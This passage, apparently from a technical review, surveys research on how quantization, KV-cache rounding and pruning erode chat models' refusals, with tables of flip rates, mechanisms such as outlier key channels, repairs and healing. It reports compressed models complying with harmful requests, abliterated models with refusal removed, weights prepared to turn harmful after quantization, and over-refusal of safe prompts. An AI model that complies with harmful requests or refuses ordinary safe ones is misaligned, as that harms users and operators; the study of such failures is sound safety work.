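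Kharinaev and colleagues also built a harder test, OpenSafetyMini, because the models scored nearly the same on existing safety questions. They took questions from an older set, kept those that GPT-4o judged a model more likely than not to decline, and checked the ones they kept by hand, which left 1,067 questions. The table gives the share of answers that a second model labelled safe. That model agreed with human raters 92% of the time.

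| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |

With about a thousand questions, differences of a point or two could be chance, but several here are much larger. QUIK was the safest 4-bit method on Llama and the least safe on Mistral. On Llama, the 2-bit AQLM build gave more safe answers than the 4-bit QuIP# build. Halving the bits in QuIP# barely lowered Llama's safety score but lowered Mistral's by nine points. Knowing that a model runs in 4 bits is therefore not enough for an operator to judge its safety well.

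When activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing a text, are also stored in 4 bits, scores on a safety test can collapse completely or largely hold up, depending on the compression method. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested five models compressed this way on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. In the main comparison, which covers three of the five, the 16-bit chat models scored between 50.0% and 69.4%. After plain rounding or GPTQ, all six compressed versions scored between 35.7% and 37.5%, and such similar scores from such different models look like guessing. Scores fell far less with methods that first rotate or rescale the numbers so that a few extreme values no longer stretch the range. On Llama 3.1 8B, four of these methods scored 51.6% to 57.5%, against 62.6% for the original model.

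SafetyBench can detect that a model has lost its knowledge of what is dangerous, but not that it has stopped acting on that knowledge. Kharinaev and colleagues ran it on an "abliterated" Llama, a copy with its internal refusal direction removed. The copy scored 73.9%, the same as the original, although human raters judged 37.0% of its open-ended answers unsafe, against 7.4% for the original.

### Models that become no less safe

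*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the strongest recent support for the earlier, more optimistic view. Prasad and Pal tested nine chat models from six families in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, at six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. (Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one.) A panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses. In seven of the nine models, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer (attack success) stayed the same or fell at 4 bits.

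A lower attack rate can mean that a model refuses more often or that its harmful answers have become less useful. Kharinaev and colleagues also cite Belkhiter and colleagues (2024), who found that quantized models withstood complex jailbreaks better than the originals. Centred noise could produce such improvements in a model that starts with many harmful answers, but it can't easily explain them in a model that already refuses almost everything, since nearly every changed answer would be a lost refusal.

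Among the nine models, SmolLM3-3B had the clearest loss of safety. It was the least safe before quantization, and its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Similarly, Kadadekar's audit found the largest hidden loss of refusals in a one-billion-parameter model. But *Q-resafe* (2025) found higher safety risks even in 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a Llama chat model that started with an attack success rate of 0.3%. Some of the quantizers in that study retrain the model as they compress it, and the resulting safety depended heavily on the text they used. Prasad and Pal used ready-made GPTQ and AWQ methods without such retraining.

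In Prasad and Pal's tests, sampling temperature was a larger risk than precision. At temperature 1, their measure of how often a decision changes reached 53.0% in vulnerable models, even where the average attack success barely changed. The combined damage from temperature and precision was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects, as would often happen with independent sources of noise. For example, independent noise sources with standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to give 5, not 7, so if decision changes grow in proportion to the noise, the second source adds less than it would alone.

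The study tested three precision levels, but it can't show the shape of any decline in safety as bit width falls. The 8-bit builds used GPTQ and the 4-bit builds used AWQ, so the method changed along with the precision. The study also didn't test below 4 bits, where most of the new biases in the BBQ series appeared.

Research since Hong and colleagues' study has mainly changed how far one can generalise from a good average. Many 4-bit models refuse harmful requests about as reliably as their originals. But the result for one build does not carry over to another model or quantizer, and a steady average can hide both improvements and declines. All of these studies also concern accidental damage, but someone can deliberately prepare a model's weights so that it behaves safely at full precision and harmfully only after quantization.

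### When the format of the conversation breaks

Some failures don't involve a choice between refusing and complying. A chat model must produce a special marker at the end of its reply so that the program can hand the conversation back to the user. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* describes a Qwen2.5-3B build in MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, that sometimes missed this marker and invented the user's next message. This happened in 10.5% of replies to 200 harmless prompts, and in none of the replies from the study's other builds. Ending a turn depends on a single token choice, much as a refusal depends on its first few tokens, so a model can fail to end its turn and still write fluently.

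Such failures become common at lower precision. *QuantiBias* counted how often models repeated the prompt instead of answering it. On one set of bias prompts, this happened in at most 0.4% of answers at 4 bits and above. The rate rose to 26.1% for a Qwen build in llama.cpp's IQ2 format, which uses roughly 2 bits per weight, and to 53.0% for one in the smaller IQ1_M format. A separately produced 1-bit model, Bonsai-27B, repeated the prompt in only 5.6% of answers, so the compression method matters here too, as well as the number of bits. A Gemma build in IQ2 instead hit the 4,096-token limit on more than half of the prompts in another set.

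These breakdowns distort safety scores unless evaluators check for them. A prompt about a stereotype usually contains the stereotype, so a model that repeats the prompt appears to endorse it. *QuantiBias* excludes these echoes because they would otherwise inflate the rise in bias measured at 2 bits. In refusal tests, the error can go the other way, because a judge that counts garbled text as a refusal makes the model look safer.

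### Degradation or collapse?

Wrong but fluent decisions resemble what Zhou and colleagues call signal degradation, and broken replies resemble what they call computation collapse. In a collapse, key components stop working and destroy the signal in the early layers. Zhou and colleagues tested the distinction by trying repairs that need no further training. The repairs reduced signal degradation but did nothing for collapse, which they think requires rebuilding parts of the model's structure.

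Safety changes at 4 bits mostly look like degradation rather than collapse. They are usually small, go in both directions and affect particular answers. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the inputs with the largest errors depend on precise activations in the late layers, whereas collapse begins in the early ones. Part of the loss is also recoverable. Wee and colleagues adjusted the rescaling step before quantization to keep the compressed model's outputs close to those of the safety-trained model and away from those of the model before safety training. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the SafetyBench score from 57.5% to 60.1%, closing about half of the remaining gap, with almost no effect on perplexity. The exceptions are models whose activations were simply rounded to 4 bits. On Qwen2-7B, their perplexity exceeded 5,000, which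 is probably too high to result from small errors accumulating in components that otherwise work.

At 3 bits, the BBQ results still suggest degradation in Qwen and Mistral, which gave valid and mostly unbiased answers. Phi is harder to classify. Its changed answers were consistent from run to run, which makes a complete breakdown less likely, but its perplexity rose sharply, which suggests that more than a few narrow decisions had changed.

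Two-bit models show both mechanisms, sometimes in the same version. Five linguists rated the 2-bit QuIP# version of Llama 3.1 8B for Kharinaev and colleagues. Unsafe answers had risen from 7.4% to 13.5%, and gibberish or repetitive ones from 0.7% to 6.3%, so coherent harmful replies and broken-down replies contributed about equally to the fall in safe answers. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning itself failed in 2-bit models, with some unable to find a path to the answer and others failing to commit to one. But 2-bit models don't always collapse, as the 2-bit AQLM version of Llama gave 89.0% safe answers.

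Prosvirnin and colleagues point out that a model may fail to recognise a dangerous request, or may recognise it and comply anyway, and that its reply can be the same in either case. To tell these apart, they examine the model's internal state just before it replies and check whether words related to danger are more prominent for harmful prompts than for harmless ones that sound alarming. A more direct test would be to apply Zhou and colleagues' repairs to a build that no longer refuses harmful requests. If the repairs restored its refusals, the loss would be degradation, and an operator might be able to fix the build instead of discarding it.

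## What happens when the attention cache is stored in fewer bits?

Studies of quantized weights rarely show a clear threshold, partly because few of them test enough precision levels. The sharpest drops in refusal come from a study of the KV cache, in which Xu and colleagues left the weights of eleven open chat models unchanged and rounded only the stored keys and values, so every change in behaviour came from the cache. Rounding keeps all the earlier tokens, whereas cache eviction deletes some of them. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) found that eviction damages some instructions more than others.

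The models range from Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to Qwen2.5-72B. Xu and colleagues gave them 1,894 prompts, which included AdvBench, HarmBench, XSTest, 541 instruction-following tasks from IFEval and 63 of the researchers' own prompts. The models had no system prompt, always chose the most likely next token and stopped after 256 tokens.

The main tests used one step size for all the numbers in a token's key vector at a given layer, and one for all the numbers in its value vector. This is about the simplest way to round a cache, and many of the results depend on it.

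### Where refusals disappear

The table gives the share of AdvBench refusals that became compliance at each precision. The last two columns give perplexity as a multiple of its 16-bit value.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | × 6,900 | × 10,700 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | × 1.03 | × 1.35 |
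| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | × 1.10 | × 2.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | × 1.03 | × 1.26 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | × 1.19 | × 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | × 1.09 | × 9.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% | × 1.03 | × 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | × 1.12 | × 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | × 1.10 | × 3.6 |
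| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | × 1.02 | × 1.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | × 1.02 | × 1.5 |

Six of the eleven models lost less than 4% of their refusals at one precision and at least half of their refusals at one bit lower. This drop came between 4 and 3 bits for DeepSeek-7B, and between 3 and 2 bits for the last five models in the table. These drops are thresholds, at least when precision is measured in whole bits. Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-1.5-9B had already lost between 10% and 20% of their refusals at 3 bits, and lost most of the rest at 2.

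Larger models fail at lower bit counts than smaller ones, but they still fail. At 4 bits, Mistral-Small-24B kept all its refusals, while Mistral-7B lost 15.2%. At 2 bits, even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen lost almost all of its refusals.

Qwen2.5-7B fails earliest. On the study's own prompts, it lost 5 of 18 refusals at 6 bits and 15 of 18 at 5 bits. Xu and colleagues also ran this model on IFEval at 7 bits. It completed 69.5% of the tasks correctly at 16 bits, 59.9% at 8, 31.1% at 7 and 16.8% at 6. This decline is steep but continuous, though it would look like a cliff between 8 and 6 bits without the 7-bit result. Xu and colleagues did not test quantizers with five, six or seven levels, which would fill the gap between 2 bits (four levels) and 3 bits (eight), where most of the thresholds lie.

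### Refusal and perplexity

Mistral-7B at 4 bits is the study's example of refusals disappearing while perplexity holds steady. Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is arguably more worrying. Its perplexity rose by 26%, and it complied with 20.1% of the AdvBench requests and 38.3% of the HarmBench requests that it had refused before. Mistral's switches from refusal to compliance were nearly offset by switches in the other direction, but Yi's overall refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 91.9% to 74.6%.

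In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal and perplexity both fail, but perplexity fails first. At 6 bits, perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803, while most of the refusals in the small test survived. Xu and colleagues describe the perplexity increase as 1,803-fold, but 1,803 is the perplexity itself, so the increase is about 277-fold.

Llama 3.1 8B shows the reverse of Mistral's pattern. At 3 bits its perplexity was nearly five times higher, but only 1.7% of its AdvBench refusals flipped. However, it also wrongly refused 30.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 7.6%.

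Xu and colleagues summarise their findings as sharp transitions that standard metrics cannot detect. Their figures show both sharp transitions and hard-to-detect losses, but in different models. On AdvBench, perplexity rose nearly fivefold or more every time a model lost more than 40% of its refusals, so an operator who checked perplexity would have rejected every build that had lost most of its refusals. The losses that perplexity would have missed or barely shown were between about 5% and 20%, and they occurred in models that declined in stages.

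This also fits the margin model, in which centred noise cannot flip more than half of refusals. The largest losses occurred in models whose general ability to predict text had broken down.

### How one large value erases the others

The proposed cause of the damage is a few channels with very large values. *KIVI* (2024), which introduced a widely used cache quantizer, found that certain fixed channels of the key vectors have far larger magnitudes than the rest, while value vectors show no such pattern. When all channels share one step size, the channel with the largest values determines it.

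Suppose the ordinary channels of a key vector lie between −1 and 1 and one outlier channel reaches 30, so the shared range is 31. Two ordinary channels that carry information the model uses to refuse have values of 0.7 and −0.4. The quantizer keeps one of its levels at zero.

| Rounding | Step size | Levels available between −1 and 1 | 0.7 becomes | −0.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared step, 8 bits | 0.12 | 17 | 0.73 | −0.36 |
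| Shared step, 6 bits | 0.49 | 5 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Shared step, 4 bits | 2.07 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Own step per channel, 4 bits | 0.13 | 16 | 0.67 | −0.40 |

When all channels share one step size at 4 bits, every ordinary value rounds to zero and its information is lost. Giving each channel its own step size preserves nearly all of that information at the same number of bits.

Across the experiments, the precision of the keys matters most. Rounding only the keys of Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits flipped 92.2% of its refusals, while rounding only the values flipped 0.6%. In five of the six models that lost at least 18 AdvBench refusals at 4 bits, rounding only the keys caused 76% to 102% as many flips as rounding both keys and values. In the sixth, Phi-3.5-mini, it caused 46% as many. Outliers probably explain only part of this, because *VecInfer* (2025) reports that keys remain more sensitive than values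 even after a transformation that suppresses the outliers.

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) traces Qwen's outliers to a constant, or bias, that the model adds to its keys. This constant reaches 402 in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Llama models have no such constant. Because it is the same for every token, a quantizer can subtract it before rounding and add it back afterwards, as *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) points out. *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026) found key values in Qwen2.5-7B more than 250 times the median in some layers, compared with at most about ten times in Mistral. It also found that Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of 18,079 with simple 4-bit rounding, which separately confirms that Qwen's text quality collapses but doesn't show whether its refusals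 do too.

### Is refusal more exposed than everything else?

Outliers explain why a coarse cache does damage, but they do not by themselves explain why refusal would suffer before perplexity. Xu and colleagues explain this using α, the energy-concentration ratio, which compares the signal energy per dimension in the refusal directions with the average. The lower α is, the more exposed refusal is to evenly spread noise.

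An outlier lowers α for every other channel. Suppose one channel has the value 30 and 99 have the value 0.5. The average squared value is 9.2, but an ordinary channel's is 0.25, so α, the ratio of the two, is 0.027, and the ordinary channel is about 37 times more exposed than the average suggests. The ordinary channels that the model needs for predicting plain text are equally exposed, so outliers can explain why refusal fails first only if refusal depends on ordinary channels more heavily than text prediction does. The study does not measure α in any model.

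It measures how much of the rounding error points along the refusal direction in two models, each at its most sensitive layer. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B was 8.2 times that for Mistral-7B. Qwen's total error was also 4.5 times larger, so the difference comes more from the size of the error than from its direction.

A second experiment rounded selected channels in Qwen's first layer. Rounding everything except the top 5% of outlier channels flipped 75.1% of AdvBench refusals, while rounding a random 5% flipped none. Xu and colleagues take such results as evidence that it matters which channels are damaged, not just how many. But the first group is 19 times the size of the second, and rounding a random half of the channels flipped 49.3%. It is fairer to compare groups of the same size. Rounding only the top 5% of outlier channels flipped 16.1% of refusals, while rounding a random 5% flipped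 none.

The evidence about layers is stronger. When Xu and colleagues rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits, rounding Qwen's first layer flipped 82.9% of AdvBench refusals, and only one other layer exceeded 2%. In Mistral-7B, 11 of the 32 layers each flipped more than 10%. Consistent with this, all 465 of Qwen's flipped replies at 4 bits departed from the original at the first token, while Mistral's 50 departed at the eighth token on average.

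In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou attribute a model's place on this scale, from concentrated to distributed refusal, to post-training. But Qwen's vulnerability comes at least partly from pre-training, because the pre-trained models already have the large key constants.

### Per-Channel Reduction

Giving each channel its own step size should help if outliers are crushing the channels that carry refusal. It should help little if refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, since a shared step already suits those. Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR, turns this into a measurement:

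PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a separate step for each channel) / (flip rate with one shared step)

Xu and colleagues compute PCR at the critical layer, the one that flips the most refusals when they round only that layer. In their tests of Qwen2.5-7B on their own prompts, rounding with a shared step flipped 33 refusals and rounding with separate steps flipped 15, so PCR is 1 − 15/33, or 54.5%.

They also derive a version for squared error. If R is the shared range and R_c the range of a channel c that carries refusal,

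PCR for squared error = 1 − (average of R_c²) / R²

In the worked example, where R_c is 2 and R is 31, separate step sizes remove 99.6% of the squared error. For a refusal channel with a range of 30, they would remove only 6%.

The full procedure takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. The operator rounds each layer in turn, using at least 50 prompts, and counts the layers that flip more than 20% of refusals. The operator then computes PCR from 20 prompts and chooses a repair:

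- A PCR above 70%, with no more than three badly affected layers, calls for Group-64, which gives every 64 channels their own step size.
- A PCR below 30% calls for keeping the critical layers at 16 bits.
- Values in between, or damage spread over four or more layers, call for a mixture of the two.

### What the repairs recover

Each of the nine models in the main comparison lost fewer refusals after repair. The tests used AdvBench and a precision at which most of the models had begun to fail.

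| Model | Cache bits | Repair | Extra cache memory | Refusals lost before | Refusals lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | First two layers at 16 bits | 7% | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Group-64 | 3% | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 | Group-64 | 3% | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 | Group-64 | 3% | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% | 43.8% | 6.9% |
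| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 | Group-64 | 3% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | Group-64 | 3% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | Group-64 | 3% | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | Group-64 | 3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Most of these repairs add less than 1% to the time a reply takes, but the one for Phi-3.5-mini adds more. Mistral-7B, the model whose losses show up least in perplexity, still has about half of its losses after repair. Llama had almost nothing to repair at 4 bits, and in a harsher 3-bit test Group-64 made it worse. Keeping more layers at 16 bits can also increase losses. Qwen lost 0.6% of its refusals with three layers protected and 5.8% with four.

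PCR is less convincing than the repairs. Qwen, Phi and Yi-1.5-9B have PCRs between 50% and 56%, so under the published rules each should get a mixture of repairs, but the table shows a single repair for each. PCR also varies with the prompts. On AdvBench, Qwen's PCR is 74%, and since only two of its layers are badly affected, the rules would then lead to Group-64 alone, which leaves Qwen losing 88.2% of its refusals. The layer-by-layer scan is a better guide because it identifies Qwen's first layer directly.

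Xu and colleagues report that PCR predicted the right direction for every model, including with the KIVI quantizer, which gives each key channel its own step size. But KIVI never increased the flip rate in their tests, so a rule that always predicted an improvement would have scored as well. PCR was only weakly related to the size of the improvement, with a rank correlation of about 0.14 between PCR and the share of refusals recovered across the eight models tested. For example, DeepSeek-7B has the second-highest PCR, but at 2 bits KIVI cut its refusal losses only from 85.3% to 66.4%, compared with a drop from 91.8% to 2.9% for Gemma-2-9B.

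Xu and colleagues tried a much simpler measure, a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, and it worked surprisingly well at moderate precision. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 0.6% of the refusals it made under that prompt at 16 bits, a smaller loss than with Group-64. At 2 bits, the prompt still helped five of the nine models but harmed the other four, including Llama, whose losses rose from 58.1% to 74.4%.

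### Eight-bit caches in a serving program

Few operators would run a 2-bit cache with such simple rounding, so the 8-bit result is the most relevant in practice. Xu and colleagues served Qwen2.5-7B with vLLM on an ordinary NVIDIA card and sent it 100 AdvBench requests. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99 of them. With the FP8 format e5m2, it complied with 30 of those 99 (30.3%). With e4m3, the more precise FP8 format, it complied with 7 (7.1%, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 13.9%). Simulated 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced levels had changed only 0.2% of refusals to compliance.

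Eight-bit formats can differ in precision. The e5m2 format uses five bits for the exponent and two for the fraction, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. Between 256 and 512, its levels are 64 apart. If one of Qwen's key channels contains a constant in the hundreds, rounding would erase small differences between tokens in that channel. The damage would then be in the outlier channels themselves, rather than in their neighbours as in the worked example.

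The test shows that a standard setting can remove refusals in a real serving program, though it covers only one model, which has unusually large key constants. Because Xu and colleagues do not report perplexity for the two formats, the test does not show that a quality check would have missed the loss.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. With Qwen's cache at 4 bits, refusals on AdvBench fell from 87.5% to zero, and the share of accepted drafts fell from 38.8% to 23.5%. At 3 bits, refusals were still at zero, but the share of accepted drafts was 43.4%, higher than in the original. An operator would therefore learn little about safety from the share of accepted drafts.

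### Broken replies, simple rounding and older models

Some refusal rates at low precision depend on how the judge treats damaged text. With Llama at 3 bits, rounding only the keys flipped 18 refusals, but rounding both keys and values flipped just 8. Xu and colleagues examined the 16 requests that flipped only when the keys alone were rounded. Those replies were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters, but with both rounded, the replies to the same requests averaged 76 characters and were mostly garbled, and the judge had counted them as refusals. Adding those 16 to the 8 would raise Llama's loss from 1.7% to 5.0%, which is still small, but some of its apparent robustness comes from replies too broken to be harmful.

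With a 4-bit cache, Qwen complied with about 90% of the AdvBench requests it had previously refused, yet it refused 97.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 4.8%. It is unclear why the model refused so many safe prompts, since one that had only lost its refusals would answer them. The judge alone cannot explain the loss of refusals on harmful requests, because human labellers, who were told to count nonsense as refusal, put that loss at 90.5%.

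Most of the tests simulated a low-precision cache by rounding each number and immediately converting it back to 16 bits. Using a simulation instead of real low-precision storage seems to make little difference. When Xu and colleagues stored Qwen's cache in real 4-bit integers, the model lost all 19 refusals in a small test, and 8-bit integers gave the same result as the simulation. Adding up to 8,192 tokens of filler text before the request did not consistently increase the losses.

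The choice of quantizer matters far more. *Dual-QK* (2026) reviews current methods, which use a separate step size for each key channel, store outliers separately, or rotate the vectors to spread large values over many channels. Xu and colleagues tried rotation on four models. At 2 bits, it reduced Gemma-2-9B's losses from 91.7% to zero but increased Qwen2.5-7B's from 80.2% to 92.4%. Gemma's threshold at 2 bits therefore depends on both the model and the quantizer, and rotation moves it below 2 bits. *VecInfer* reports no loss of quality at 4 bits on long-context tasks, but it did not test refusal.

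The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and no independent group appears to have repeated the refusal threshold measurements on these or newer models. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 145* covers cache quantization and safety in three models with one to three billion parameters, but only in the e4m3 format, where losses should be modest at most, judging by the larger study.

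## What happens when parameters are removed by pruning?

Pruning deletes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas quantization slightly changes every weight. Researchers have tracked capability while pruning one layer at a time, so the evidence for thresholds is better for pruning than for quantization, though very little of it concerns refusal.

### Ways to prune a model

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, and the share of zeros is the model's sparsity. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. Wanda, a widely used alternative, also considers the size of the input that each weight multiplies:

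score = |weight| × ‖input‖

Wanda would delete a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 before a smaller weight of 0.1 on an input of size 20, because the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 2.

Structured pruning removes whole components and leaves a smaller model of the ordinary kind. It comes in three main forms:

- Width pruning removes channels or attention heads from within layers.
- Depth pruning removes entire layers.
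- Expert pruning applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel sub-networks (experts) and send each token through only a few of them.

Depth pruning is possible because removing a layer that adds little to the residual stream doesn't change the next layer's input much. A common method scores each layer by its Block Influence, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after the layer, and removes the layers with the lowest scores first.

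Developers often retrain the pruned model briefly, a step called healing. Healing can matter more than the choice of what to remove. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), healed models that had lost a quarter of their layers performed about equally well whichever layers were removed, even when they were chosen at random. When half the layers were removed, the choice mattered again. After healing, the best method scored 42.2 and random removal scored 20.5, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

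### Where language models collapse

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed increasingly large blocks of layers from seven language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. It dropped once they had removed about 20% of layers in Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral-7B and 45 to 55% in Llama 2 models.

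After healing, the models' loss at predicting web text, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose slowly and steadily through the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Before healing, the loss had jumped at about the same point as accuracy. The healing data came from the same web collection as the test text, so healing trained the models on the task that the loss measures. An operator who heals a model on ordinary text and then checks its perplexity is likely to miss a collapse that the same check would have caught before healing.

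Some abilities decline as soon as pruning begins. Gromov and colleagues found that removing any number of layers harmed mathematical reasoning. *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression* (2026), which reduces both parameters and tokens, reports more of a steepening decline than an abrupt drop in language understanding: scores fell by 10% as sparsity rose to 30%, and by another 25% as it rose from 30% to 60%. Language modelling declined almost linearly after the first 10% of sparsity.

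Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, offer an explanation for the cliff. They applied a model's output layer to its intermediate vectors, to see which answer to a multiple-choice question it would give if it stopped at each layer. For every layer they calculated an average margin:

margin = average of (score of the correct option − highest score of any wrong option)

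In most cases the margin is negative through the early layers and then suddenly turns positive. This happens at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this point the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase. Their pruning procedure removes decisive layers first, which weakens the margin but leaves it positive. Once it starts removing silent layers too, the margin never becomes positive and accuracy collapses. In the margin model, this differs from noise pushing a decision across the boundary, because the pruned network stops before a decision has formed.

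Models with a later transition layer tolerate less pruning. Across pairs of models and tasks, the transition layer correlated with the critical pruning ratio at r = −0.96. But the pairs come from only three models, and Qwen3-4B differs from the two Llama models on both measures. A line usually fits two clusters of points well, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

The single-layer experiments also complicate the division into phases. Removing layer 17 of Llama 3 8B, just before the transition, reduced average accuracy over seven tasks to 68.7%. Removing layer 16, also in the silent phase, reduced it only to 74.8%, close to the 75.9% measured after removing layer 19 in the decisive phase. Not every early layer is therefore indispensable. The results better support the claim that a model needs enough layers in total to reach a decision.

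Fine-tuning could not always make up for missing layers. With 12 of Llama 3's 32 layers removed (37.5%), fine-tuning partly restored the transition. With 13 removed (40.6%), the margin improved but stayed negative. Removing one more layer was therefore enough to make the model unrepairable, at least for multiple-choice questions and this training recipe.

### Pruning as a phase transition

Physicists have a ready description for a system that works until it loses one connection too many. In percolation theory, a network stays connected as links disappear, down to a critical density at which it falls apart. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, apply this idea to two small image networks of four and five layers, which classify handwritten characters. They removed the weakest connections in 5,000 equal steps and retrained the networks as they went.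 Near the collapse, they describe accuracy A by

A ∝ (p − p_c)^μ

where p is the share of connections left, p_c is the critical share and μ is a fitted exponent. The four-layer network kept working until only about 1% of its connections remained.

The formula describes a second-order phase transition, in which performance falls steeply but continuously to its floor. For the four-layer network on the harder set of characters, fluctuations were too large to estimate the exponent reliably.

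Larger image models also collapse abruptly when pruned. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (Liu, Praveen and Sheng, 2026) reports that VGG16, a convolutional network, collapsed near 98% sparsity with unstructured pruning and 90% with structured pruning. A vision transformer, which is built more like a language model, collapsed near 60%. The damage was concentrated in a few layers or types of component.

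These results support the idea that pruning can produce thresholds, but the critical values do not apply to language models, which lost their multiple-choice accuracy after 20 to 55% of their layers were removed. *Capability-Guided Compression* (2026) credits Ma and colleagues (2026) with the first systematic account of phase transitions in compressed language models, covering pruning, quantization and low-rank approximation. None of this work tests whether refusal has its own critical point.

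### What healing restores

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal in four depth-pruned chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. Llama and OLMo each lost two of their 16 layers, SmolLM2 lost four of 24, and Qwen2.5 lost seven of 28. The models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe XSTest prompts before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

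The models lost more of their other abilities, keeping at most 5% of their original score at calling software functions and at most 7% at mathematics. Llama lost function calling abruptly, keeping at least three quarters of its score after losing one layer and none after losing two. An operator who tested function calling would have rejected all four models before considering safety.

Some of the lost refusals may also be nonsense replies. Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if its opening contained one of 27 typical phrases, so nonsense counted as compliance. The cache study used the opposite rule. Dhoka and colleagues also did not check whether the compliant replies were harmful. The phrase matching was fairly reliable, agreeing with a human labeller on 92% of 240 replies.

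The healing data consisted of examples written by the unpruned model. The standard mixture divided one million tokens equally among six kinds of data, one of which mixed harmful and harmless requests. Training on this mixture restored the combined safety score, the average of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the answer rate on safe ones, to 96–104% of its original value. Mathematics recovered to only 15–38%. Refusal seems comparatively easy to reteach if the training data include examples of it.

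Qwen shows how much depends on that condition:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Combined safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 97% | 51% | 0.73 |
| Pruned, healed without safety data | 50% | 6% | 0.72 |

An automated planner chose the healing mixture in the second row and allocated no tokens to safety data. The resulting model answers half of the unsafe prompts, yet its combined score is almost unchanged because it also stopped refusing safe ones. With the standard mixture, Qwen again refused too much, including 59% of safe prompts. Healing restored both good and bad behaviors of the original model when the data contained them.

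### When the pruned model refuses too much

*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite failure. The researchers pruned four Qwen models, retrained each on about 50,000 examples of household commands and tested them on more than 19,500 requests. They removed 10 to 50% of the parameters from the three dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and 10 to 90% of the experts from the fourth, a mixture-of-experts model.

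With 10% of parameters removed, seven of the eight combinations of dense model and pruning method lost less than 0.6% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe abrupt drops in accuracy beyond this narrow safe range. The models lost accuracy on details before they lost the general task. At 50%, accuracy at choosing the right device had fallen by an average of 24.2 points, and accuracy at choosing the type of setting by 14.5.

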